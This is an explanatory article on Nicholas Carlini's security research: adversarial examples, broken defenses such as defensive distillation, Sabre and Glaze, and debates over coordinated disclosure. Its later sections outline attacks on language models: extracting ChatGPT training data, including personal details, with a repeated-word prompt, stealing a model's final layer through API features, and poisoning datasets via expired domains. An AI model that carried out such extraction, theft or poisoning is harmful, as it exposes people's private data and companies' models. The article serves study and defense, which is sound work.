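# Nicholas Carlini on attack research and publishing security findings

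## What does it mean to attack a machine learning system, and what has breaking defenses shown?

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher known for breaking defenses of machine learning systems. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and stayed on when it merged into Google DeepMind. In March 2025 he announced in a blog post, *Career Update* (2025), that he was moving to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He was still there in April 2026, when he appeared on the security podcast Risky Business (*Feature Interview*, 2026). His blog contains research essays, including "Why I Attack", in which he justifies his line of work. It also contains programming projects he calls "useless code", such as a tic-tac-toe game written as a single call to a text-printing function, a clone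 of the shooter Doom in 13 kilobytes, and a working processor inside Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules).

Most of Carlini's papers present attacks. In this field, an attack is a demonstrated way to make a machine learning system fail, leak data or reveal its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A defense is a method that its inventors claim will stop some class of attacks.

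### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In an extreme case from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel in a photograph, which no eye can detect. A widely used image classifier then assigned the photograph to whatever category they had chosen.

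Data poisoning means planting material in a training set to change what the model learns. Popular image datasets consist largely of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. Carlini bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of each dataset, which would have been enough to poison models trained on them. Training-data extraction recovers text or images that a model memorized. He and his co-authors extracted hundreds of training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, just by querying it, and some contained personal information. Model stealing recovers a model's hidden parameters or design from its answers to queries. In 2020 he and two colleagues used this approach to copy a network's parameters almost exactly, one layer at a time.

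Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, and the long debate over whether those defenses work has shaped how Carlini thinks about attack research in general.

Whether a defense has failed depends on its threat model, which states what its authors assume the attacker knows, can do and wants. A spam filter whose attacker cannot see the model needs a different test from the vision system of a self-driving car. For images, the usual threat model limits the attacker to small changes, such as altering no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded that this limit matches real threats poorly. They kept it because it is precise, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic rules. They also wrote that someone who beats a defense by making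 larger changes than its threat model allows has learned something useful but has not broken the defense.

The same researchers insisted on assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Testing a defense under this rule requires an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defense, rather than a rerun of older attacks.

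### How a defense passes its own tests

What a tester wants to know is how badly the model does on the worst input the threat model permits. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, a model *f*, a measure of error *L* (the "loss") and a limit ε on how far the image may move, that quantity is

max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*), over all *x′* within distance ε of *x*.

Nobody can compute this by trying every *x′*, so testers usually search using gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The tester calculates the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel to raise the error fastest, then changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, brings the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. If the model now mislabels the image, it is an adversarial example.

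A search that finds no bad inputs shows much less than one that does, because the true maximum may be far higher than anything the search reached. A defender can therefore improve the score either by removing the bad inputs or by distorting the gradient, so that the search stalls or goes in the wrong direction and misses bad inputs that are still there. The score looks the same in both cases, and a defender can distort the gradient without intending to.

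Defensive distillation was an early case. Its inventors trained one network, then used its output probabilities (such as 80% a seven, 20% a one) as the labels for training a second network of the same architecture. In both rounds they divided the network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. They set the temperature back to 1 once the finished model was in use. The defense reduced the success rate of the first attack they tried from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also held against a second, faster attack.

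Carlini and Wagner found that training at a temperature of 100 had pushed the network to produce raw scores about a hundred times larger than normal. At temperature 1, those scores gave probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to exactly zero, which left the search with no direction to follow. In a first short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they shrank the scores again, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and fooled the defended network on 96.4% of images. Their later attacks reached 100%. The defense's inventors had found that higher temperatures gave more protection, but Carlini and Wagner measured how far an image had to move before the network mislabeled it and found essentially no relation to temperature (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature had disabled the tests without making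 the network less fragile. The quicker attack kept failing even after they rescaled the scores, and they wrote that they did not know why.

That longer paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017, became one of the most cited in computer security. In the blog post *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalled that he and Wagner had meant it for a workshop because the attack was so simple, and sent it to a more respected conference only when the workshop moved its deadline. One reviewer told them to try a machine learning venue instead. In the final reviews, reviewers found "no real insights" in the paper and no clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning at all.

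Carlini thinks the paper was right in its main message, that robustness should be tested with attacks built on gradient descent. Researchers at the time preferred hand-made tricks for choosing which pixels to flip. Those worked on undefended networks, but attacking a defended network is much harder, and someone who needs all their ingenuity for the basic attack has none left for adapting it. He finds more faults than strengths in the paper. The attack was too complicated, with thousands of steps and many refinements that each helped by perhaps 5%, and other researchers soon published a a simpler version that was better because it was simpler. He also didn't name his attack. He had not read the work on attacking machine learning from before 2014, so the paper made the field look newer than it was. It considered only small changes to an input, though a real attacker can often change as much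 as they like. Two of its equations are wrong, and he has left them uncorrected because he regards a paper as a record of when it was written. He attributes most of its success to lucky timing and believes someone else would have done the work just as well.

### The 2018 defenses

By 2018 researchers were routinely testing their defenses with gradient-based attacks, and new defenses were appearing that seemed to survive them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the nine defenses at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. The three authors broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model its own authors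 had chosen. (One of the seven was a detection method whose inventors said they had not intended it as a defense.)

One method recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, which left an attacker's search no smooth slope to follow. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it learns to classify them correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs. An attack that replaced the missing slope with a smooth approximation reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the recoding scored 47%. The recoding had made the model weaker because the model had trained against an attack that the recoding made less effective.

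The two defenses that did not break were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reported that they could not reduce the robustness claimed for either, using the same tools that broke the other seven. This makes those seven results more convincing, because an attack method that defeated every defense might only show that the rules favored the attacker. The two claims that held up were modest, though, and one was for only about 16% accuracy under attack.

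The paper also listed symptoms that a reader can check without writing any code. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step attack. An attacker who may change the image without limit should succeed every time, and if the reported success rate is lower, the attack was malfunctioning. The paper won a best-paper award at ICML, another leading conference, and the award came with a second talk. Carlini (2018) said in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that he had spent that talk entirely on advice about testing. That advice grew into the 2019 guidelines, which explain that capable people fool themselves because, after months of building a defense and watching ordinary attacks fail, they have to switch to trying as hard as they can to break it.

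The share of defense papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but this did not make the defenses reliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defenses, most of which had been tested with an adaptive attack, and got past all thirteen. Often that test had reused an attack built for a different defense. The team had picked the thirteen in advance to cover different ideas and reported every one, which makes it less likely that they chose easy targets. They wrote to the researchers behind each defense before submitting. All but one group acknowledged the results, and the remaining group did not reply. The team cautioned that the ideas behind some of these defenses might still have merit, but the evidence offered for them did not establish it.

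In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. They remarked that researchers in the field no longer treat breaking a single defense as a contribution in itself. In the slides for a 2019 keynote, Carlini had similarly called breaking a defense useful and "teaching a lesson" better.

### Sabre

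*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines a single defense, Sabre, and its broader lesson is mostly about how that defense got published. Sabre filters an image before it reaches the classifier, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top security conferences, accepted it in 2024. Carlini pointed to results that no correct test could produce. On a set of speech recordings, the model's accuracy rose from about 84% without an attack to as much as 96% under attack. It also kept roughly 93% accuracy against an attacker who could shift every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn every picture into the same gray rectangle. Carlini had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, find both problems using the 2019 guidelines, then checked its answers himself. This clearly implies that the reviewers should have caught them.

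The cause was one line of code. Sabre's testers had wrapped the filter in a tool meant for components that lack a usable gradient. The filter had a usable gradient, but the tool discarded it. Fixing the line, and running a longer search on one of the two image sets, reduced accuracy under attack to 0%.

Sabre's code went through three revisions, and Carlini broke each one by changing one line. The first revision added a rounding step whose gradient pointed directly away from the adversarial examples. His attack on it succeeded 100% of the time on small photographs, though with a model he had trained himself. On handwritten digits, at Sabre's preferred setting, it succeeded only 21% of the time, which was still more than the 13% that researchers had measured years earlier against that kind of rounding alone. On the second revision, accuracy fell to 0% again. On the third, it fell to 4%, well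 below random guessing, after he inserted a minus sign.

Carlini printed the authors' reply to his criticisms of the evaluation in full. They objected to the use of a language model as a judge of research, which is reasonable in general but has little bearing on two errors that a person had confirmed. They had understood "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left the design of an attack on Sabre itself to future work. On the gray rectangles, they granted the theory but answered that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". That accurately describes what the tests had measured, but it means giving up the security claim, because the bad inputs existed even though the attacks in the paper had not found them.

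### What has held up

Some defenses survive adaptive attacks. According to the survey in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still resists attacks in experiments, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kind of change the model trained on. Certified defenses have a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for changes even smaller than the ones people cannot see, and they need a lot of extra computation.

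Defenses for language models have fared no better so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve recent defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero. In *Position* (2025, published by ICML in 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue that even the older problem of small changes that fool image classifiers remains largely unsolved, and that the newer problems are harder to test. For an image classifier, researchers can at least agree on the worst permitted input and on whether the model got it wrong. They have no agreed limit on the input to a chatbot that must never produce "harmful" text, and no formal definition of the harm. To decide whether an attack succeeded, they often rely on a second language model, which can itself be fooled.

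## Is it right to break a tool that people rely on?

Most of the defenses that Carlini and his colleagues broke existed mainly in research papers, so the researchers who had proposed them had the most to lose. Some people were still angry with him. In a podcast interview, Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), he recalled that they had accused him of not caring about humanity and of wanting to make them look bad. He wrote "Why I Attack" (June 2024) in response. He said half of the accusation was true, because doing as much good as possible is not why he works in security.

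### Why he attacks

Carlini attacks things because he enjoys it. Someone who chose a career to save the most lives might become a doctor or study cancer, but he cannot motivate himself to do that. Instead, he multiplies how good he is at something by how much it matters, and looks for work where the product is large, provided the work leaves the world better off. He has little respect for people whose work makes the world worse, since anyone can avoid that by doing nothing.

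The hosts of the podcast Latent Space asked Carlini why he does not want to build defenses, a question DeepMind's head of security had suggested. He answered that he finds it dull and would therefore do it badly. His doctoral thesis had to include a defense, so he wrote one, but he did not enjoy the work and the chapter never became a paper.

Another of his reasons, which doesn't depend on his tastes, is that nobody knows what is secure without knowing what the best attacks are. Earlier in the interview, discussing an attack on commercial language models, he said he wanted the best known attack to be public so that people could at least prevent that one. Otherwise someone else might find it, keep quiet for a couple of months and then try it on everything.

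Enjoyment and skill explain why Carlini does this work, but they don't show that a particular attack is worth making, and he doesn't claim they do. Whether it is worth making depends on his condition that the work leave the world better off. An attack on a defense in a conference paper easily meets that condition, because it may embarrass a few researchers but stops others from relying on something that doesn't work. The condition is harder to meet once the public is using the defense. The argument for publishing attacks so that people can prevent them also holds only if someone can still fix the flaw.

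### Glaze

Glaze is a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in March 2023 to protect artists from style mimicry. To copy an artist's style, a forger trains an existing image generator a little further on some of the artist's pictures (fine-tuning). The generator can then draw anything in roughly that style. The Glaze website describes artists losing commissions, finding poor imitations online with their own names still in the files, and seeing young people give up on art as a career.

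Glaze adds a protective perturbation to a picture, a change small enough that people see the same picture while an image generator picks up a different style. A generator fine-tuned on a protected, realistic charcoal portrait, for example, might learn the style of a Jackson Pollock abstract. The Glaze team kept the code closed to make adaptive attacks harder. They say on their website that cropping a picture, compressing it or adding noise will not break the protection. They also warn that Glaze is not a permanent solution, and that a future algorithm could expose art that artists have already protected. For that warning they cite a paper Carlini co-wrote in 2021 about similar tools meant to defeat facial recognition.

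Carlini and three co-authors (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They assumed that the forger could get only protected pictures but could process them and train on them in any way. They tried four ways around each tool's protection, three of which only clean up the pictures before training, using software that anyone can download. They also ran a control in which the forger did not try to get around the protection.

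To measure the results, they chose ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each. They had it draw ten subjects in each artist's style. Paid online workers compared these images with ones from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five workers judged each pair for quality, and five judged it for style. Workers would almost never prefer the image from protected art if the protection worked perfectly, and would prefer it about half the time if the protection did nothing.

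The most effective method had a median score above 40% against all three tools. With Glaze, even the control scored 30%, although the tool's original evaluation implied a figure of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues thought this was probably because they had used a standard fine-tuning script instead of the Glaze team's. When they took the best of the four methods for each image, the forger did at least as well as with unprotected art. This comparison gives the forger four tries on protected art and only one on unprotected art, but a real forger can also try all four methods.

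They concluded that all existing protections are easy to bypass, which is true for a determined forger. The averages are less bleak, since a score of 40% is still short of 50%. Some artists kept much more protection than others, though the generator often imitated these artists badly even from unprotected pictures. None of the tools let artists check which group they were in.

The judges were lay people rather than artists. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of these tools, though a few agreed that the attacks worked on their own styles. The researchers argued that lay people's opinions matter because lay people are potential customers. That is a good answer where the harm is lost sales, but a weaker one for artists who, as the Glaze website puts it, associate their style with their very identity.

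Hönig and colleagues wrote that they published their findings to help artists decide how to protect their work and their business, and that they had told the tools' makers first. They pointed out that the tools make the published picture look worse even when they fail to protect it. Their main worry was that an insecure tool could make artists think it was safe to release their work, "putting them in a worse situation than if they had been more cautious" without any tool. They hoped for better non-technical protections.

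### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team thanked the researchers for testing the tool rigorously and for telling them before going public. Their own tests confirmed that the strongest attack removed much of the protection of version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They objected that it often greatly reduced image quality. The attack replaces many of the picture's pixels with a model's guesses, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's style. The team found the damage worst on faces, textured art and high-contrast work.

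This objection lost some force when Hönig and colleagues shared their code. The Glaze team had tested its own reconstruction of the attack, and it later updated its reply to acknowledge that the original produced better images. The workers in the 2024 study also judged the finished forgeries, so their scores already reflected any loss of quality. But the team was right that the effect depends on the style. Protection is easiest to remove from smooth, flat-colored art, where the perturbation is also most visible, according to the Glaze website, so Glaze offers the worst trade-off to artists who work in that style.

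The team released version 2.1 with what it called short-term tweaks against the attack, posted sample images to show the improvement, and promised a stronger update later. Hönig and colleagues had found that their attacks still worked on version 2.0. They accepted that 2.1 was aimed at their methods, but replied that art protected with earlier versions remained vulnerable and that a new attack could be adapted to 2.1.

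The team then described a "key difference of opinion". It took the paper to mean that nobody should release a protective tool that might one day break, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". The team disagreed, arguing that antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all imperfect but useful. Artists suffer real harm every day, it argued, and a tool can help them a lot even if someone eventually breaks it and its makers have to repair it. The team wrote that most artists understand this is an ongoing battle and will update their tools and protect their images again as needed. It thought the researchers had perhaps underestimated artists' resilience.

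The paper does not make the claim the team attributes to it, at least in the revised version, which already discusses Glaze 2.1. Its claim about artists ending up worse off applies only to those who would have been more cautious without the tool. It does not object to releasing imperfect tools as such. It comes closest when it calls for "exceptionally high degrees of confidence" in a tool that the popular press promotes widely, and when it urges researchers to look for alternatives. A reader could take those passages as advice to stop building tools like Glaze, but they fall well short of saying that partial protection is worse than none.

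Carlini rejected that view in January 2025, in *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. He said that if an artist is going to post a picture anyway, protecting it first "literally can't hurt you". He compared it to encrypting a file with a 70-bit key, which is too short to stop a determined attacker but strictly better than no encryption. He thought people should use such tools as long as they know what they are getting. He didn't mention the loss of picture quality, which his own paper counts as a drawback. He worried about artists who would otherwise have kept a picture offline but post it because of the tool, then find a year and a half later that the algorithms have changed.

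The two sides agree on more than the reply suggests. A false sense of security harms artists who post their work but wouldn't if they knew the real risk. Everyone else who uses the tool either gains something or loses a little picture quality. How many artists are in the first group is a factual question, and neither side had counted them. The Glaze team said that most or all artists understand the risk, while Hönig and colleagues said that heavy press coverage may lead artists to believe the tools work.

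### Copies that nobody can update

Suppose an artist protects a picture with Glaze in 2023 and posts it online, and a scraper (a program that collects images from the web) stores a copy. In June 2024 the attack becomes public, and the Glaze team releases version 2.1. The artist runs the original through the new version and replaces the picture on the website. Anyone who downloads the picture after that gets a copy with the stronger protection. But the scraper's stored copy still has the 2023 perturbation, and the scraper's owner can use the 2024 attack on it at any time.

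The comparison with antivirus software fails because an update to Glaze can't protect a picture that a forger has already copied. An antivirus program runs on the computer it protects, so updates reach that computer, and a spam filter can apply a new rule to the next message. Neither can undo a theft that has already happened, but the thief has to get in before the update arrives. A forger can save a picture the artist has posted and wait for a better attack. Carlini's comparison to a short encryption key is closer, since someone who has copied an encrypted file can also keep it until they are able to read it. But even that comparison makes Glaze look stronger than it is, because breaking a 70-bit key takes serious computing power, while the 2024 attacks used ordinary software.

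The team's promise that artists will "re-glaze their images as needed" therefore covers only new pictures and old ones that nobody has copied yet. For a well-known artist with years of work online, that may exclude most of the work a forger would want. Hönig and colleagues added that older images with weak or no protection make it much easier to imitate an artist who has since switched to a better tool.

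There is still a weaker case for partial protection. Many forgers are home users who will run a standard script and go no further. Glaze version 1 had an effect against them, since the control scored 30% and a useless tool would have scored about 50%. The Glaze website presents the tool as a way to protect artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take hold. A year's delay is worth something to an artist who lives on commissions, but less to one who mainly wants nobody ever to be able to copy their style.

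Carlini saw another use for Glaze, against a company that means to respect artists' wishes but picks up their work by accident because someone has reposted it. He thought this was the most likely kind of adversary. But Glaze's makers designed it mainly against people who fine-tune a generator on one artist's work. Someone who singles out an artist despite the artist's objections seems more likely than a careless company to try a second method when the first fails.

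### Later attacks

In June 2025 researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio announced LightShed, an attack on Glaze, NightShade and similar tools. NightShade goes further than Glaze and is designed to corrupt what a model learns, for instance by making it associate an artist's style with unrelated things. Artists had by then downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. Anyone can run these tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used them to produce many protected images. They then trained a model to recognize what the tools had added and used it to remove the perturbation from other images. Keeping Glaze's code secret didn't prevent the attack, because they needed only its output.

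LightShed identified 99.98% of the NightShade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. But this figure measures detection, and is only weak evidence of how well the attack cleans an image or how it does against Glaze. Later evidence on removal is mixed. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried LightShed on images protected by Mist, then trained a generator on the results. In more than 85% of comparisons, people preferred images from a generator trained on unprotected pictures, and the researchers concluded that LightShed had not effectively removed the protection. The study was small, with 15 participants looking at pictures of cats, but one of LightShed's inventors co-wrote it.

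The rest of their paper is worse news for artists. They gave protected images to general-purpose image models with a short written instruction to clean them up. This defeated a wide range of protections in eight case studies, and usually worked better than specialists' purpose-built attacks. They also tried to design protections that would withstand this method, but for one tool, which protects photographs of faces, only 17% of the images stayed protected. Glaze was not among the six schemes they tested, so its current version may do better. But a picture that a scraper stored in 2023 still has only its 2023 protection, and a forger who has that picture can now try tools that require almost no skill.

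### What publication told forgers

Hönig and colleagues argued that their attacks gave forgers little they did not already have, because the techniques were older than the protections and even low-skilled forgers could have used them from the start. That is true of the techniques, but their 2024 paper also reports that the makers of the tools had tested close variants and found them ineffective. A forger who believed those results had little reason to try. The paper showed both forgers and artists that such techniques work.

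Artists who had not yet posted their work could act on the correction, but those who had trusted the tool and already posted could do very little. Forgers now knew which method to use on the stored copies. This is the real harm in breaking a tool that people rely on, and the paper's ethics statement does not take it into account.

I think the cost was worth paying, mainly because silence would not have protected those artists for long.

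Another team had already published IMPRESS, an attack on Glaze, in late 2023. The Glaze team disputed its methods, but Hönig and colleagues found that the attack's main idea was sound. Since others were working on attacks too, keeping quiet about Glaze's weaknesses would mostly have meant that more artists posted work they would rather have kept offline.

LightShed's inventors also publicized the weakness so that artists would know about it, and TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) called the work "a wake-up call". But they were more careful with the code, which they share only on request and only for research, according to the LightShed project page. This slows down a forger who can't rebuild the attack from the paper, and it doesn't hurt artists, who need the warning but not the code.

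Even with a general warning, artists don't know how well a tool will protect their own pictures. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the same protection works much better on some artworks than on others. Their method, PATINA, predicts how well each available protection will work on a given picture, picks the weakest one that should be good enough, and warns the artist if none is. An artist who gets that warning can keep the picture offline. Carlini feared that a false sense of security would take away that choice. PATINA's predictions can't account for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

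## When should those affected be told first, and what should then be published?

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of Glaze about their attacks before going public, as security researchers usually do. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells those affected first and publishes after an agreed time, commonly 90 days. The wait gives those affected a chance to fix the flaw before attackers read about it. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw in that time, which varies widely across Carlini's own cases.

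### The 90-day deadline

The 90-day period comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For over a decade before that, Google's researchers had let the vendor (the software's maker) decide when a flaw became public. Project Zero (2019) recalled that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A vendor who thinks nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry, but Google saw growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws. So Project Zero gave vendors 90 days and then published, whether or not they had a fix. (The team uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older arrangement, in which the vendor set the date.)

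This annoyed some large vendors. The team published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, and in February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch about to ship, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Under Project Zero's current *90+30 policy*, a vendor who ships a patch in time gets another 30 days before the team publishes the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has 7 days to fix it instead of 90.

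By July 2025 the team had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. It rarely makes exceptions, but it kept Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in computer processors, private for 216 days.

### Stealing part of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns the model's internal state, a list of *h* numbers, into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. There are many more scores than internal numbers, so the scores can't vary freely. Once someone has collected *h* lists of scores, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the lists needed to reach that point reveals *h*, the model's width, which companies often keep secret and which hints at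 the model's total size. The lists also reveal the layer itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

Recovering the parameters of a commercial model without permission would be theft, so Carlini asked first. He described this on Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*. Google's lawyers refused outright, then said they would accept it if OpenAI agreed. People he knew at OpenAI agreed, as long as he deleted what he took, and he asked for their general counsel to put that in writing. The team then ran the attack, confirmed the results with OpenAI and deleted the data.

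Before publishing "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" in March 2024, Carlini and his coauthors gave 90 days' notice to every company they knew to be vulnerable, including Google. They also sent the attack to several companies whose services it didn't work on, in case a variant did. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The paper gives the widths of older models that OpenAI had retired, but at OpenAI's request it omits the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model. The team had measured that width for as little as $200. They estimated that extracting the model's whole final layer would cost about $2,000 and chose not to do it.

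The attack relied on two features that let customers make particular words more or less likely and see the probabilities the model gave to its top choices. OpenAI stopped letting customers use them together. This made the product less useful, and some customers complained. The change didn't prevent every version of the attack, since the paper also describes more expensive ones that don't need the probabilities.

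Carlini was especially pleased that OpenAI had given up a feature. He said on the podcast that GPT-4 would have been no different if all research on attacking machine learning had disappeared. By contrast, processors, databases and the internet look the way they do partly because past attacks convinced engineers to accept less useful systems. He called this one of the first attacks on machine learning to have that effect, and said he wanted more.

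A company's willingness to give up a feature shows that it took an attack seriously, but is weaker evidence of how dangerous the attack was. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer, and they knew of no way to learn the next one. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep its designs secret. The case does show that disclosure works smoothly when one company controls the system and can change it centrally, without customers having to install anything.

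### Training data from ChatGPT

In July 2023 Carlini's colleague Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt repeated a word. Almost three weeks later, the team realized that some of the resulting gibberish was text from the model's training data. They spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages word for word, as they reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). About 17% of the 15,000 outputs they checked contained memorized personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

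Carlini and his coauthors sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the standard 90 days. They thought publishing was safe because the attack had not worked on any other commercial model they tried. They also wanted to warn developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards.

OpenAI could block the prompt. ChatGPT refused it when reporters tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But the block may not have reached every copy of the model. In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter still got random text from a version hosted by Microsoft, though he could not tell whether any of it was training data.

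Even a filter that perfectly blocked repeated words would not have fixed the underlying vulnerability. A companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is a particular way of taking advantage of that flaw. The exploit here was the repeated word. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized a lot of its training data and that users could push it out of its normal chatbot behavior, so a different prompt might still extract the same text.

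So the 90 days gave OpenAI time to protect against one prompt. The people whose phone numbers the model had memorized got no notice and couldn't have done much with it. Waiting longer would have helped them only if OpenAI had used the time to find a way to deal with the memorization. But a developer deciding whether to train a model on medical records can act on the warning without a patch.

### Expired domains

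When a domain that hosts a dataset's images expires, its next owner can poison the dataset by changing the pictures that people download, and no single company could fix this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that enough domains to poison either of two large datasets would cost $60 a year. They bought six domains per dataset to see whether anyone was still downloading the pictures, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a private experiment, replacing 1,000 of 400 million images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

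The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied and suggested a fix. A maintainer can publish a digital fingerprint of each original image, and the downloading program can discard any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now come with fingerprints, and the researchers added the check to the most popular downloading program as an option.

The fix works, but it also throws away good data, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints. The fix also depends on maintainers publishing the fingerprints and on everyone who downloads the images checking them. Two older datasets of faces already had fingerprints, but almost none of the programs for downloading them checked the images against them.

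Private notice could reach only the people who maintained datasets at the time. Anyone planning a new dataset had to learn of the problem from the published paper, and publication didn't always work either, since three large datasets released later had no fingerprints. For general collections of web pages, where nobody has a trusted original to compare with, Carlini and colleagues had only partial ideas for a defense. A 90-day delay does little for a flaw like that, because there is still no patch when the delay ends.

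### Who should get the report

Carlini could get OpenAI's permission for his model-stealing attack because he knew people there and his employer had lawyers to negotiate it. Most outsiders have neither. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which has more than thirty authors, including Carlini, proposes a system that would depend less on such connections. It calls for a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI and rules of conduct for researchers who look for them. It asks AI companies to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It also proposes shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

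The last of these goes against the practice of Project Zero, which reports to whoever has to write the fix. By default it refuses to share its reports with other organizations, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. That makes sense when one vendor can repair a product for everyone. It would have worked badly for the image datasets, which had many maintainers, and for the model-stealing attack, which affected several competing companies. A shared system would save a researcher from working out who is vulnerable, but every extra recipient could leak the report, and faster delivery doesn't help when none of the recipients knows a fix.

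### Does publication help attackers?

Carlini argues that people can defend against the best known attack only if it is public, which is also one of his reasons for doing attack research. He hopes that anyone who finds a stronger attack will help others patch it and then publish too. According to the 2024 paper, the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and malicious people are likely to find it anyway.

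There is some evidence for this. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the model-stealing flaw at about the same time. Several people also noticed ChatGPT's odd reaction to repeated words in August 2023, although they didn't realize that the output was training data. The expired domains are a counterexample. That attack had been cheap and easy for years, yet Carlini and his co-authors searched two of the datasets and found no sign that anyone had used it. Publication may have given some attackers the idea. The best argument for publishing in that case is that the fix needed many strangers to cooperate, and nobody could have warned them all in secret.

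Project Zero answers the same objection differently. It usually reports a single flaw, but a real attack often requires chaining several flaws together and doing much more work. Anyone capable of that work could probably have found another way in. The team therefore believes that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers, while the deadline gets vendors to fix flaws faster.

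This reasoning doesn't apply well to language models. The ChatGPT attack was a sentence in plain English that anyone could type. Project Zero itself notes that opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for published flaws that they can exploit with little extra work. So patching flaws like these before publishing the details matters much more.

### When models find the flaws

By early 2026 Carlini was using language models to look for flaws in ordinary software. According to Risky Business, he showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finding and exploiting flaws in popular open-source projects at a security conference. In March he discussed this work on Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), whose show notes call the situation a "vulnpocalypse". The conversation partly inspired one of his interviewers, Thomas Ptacek, to write an article on why models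 are so good at finding flaws. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Ptacek's argument that this is largely a matter of searching for known patterns, that it is clear whether an exploit works, and that a software agent "never gets bored".

The people who have to fix the flaws get tired. Willison also quoted an open-source maintainer who used to receive a flood of worthless AI-written reports and now receives so many good ones that they take hours every day.

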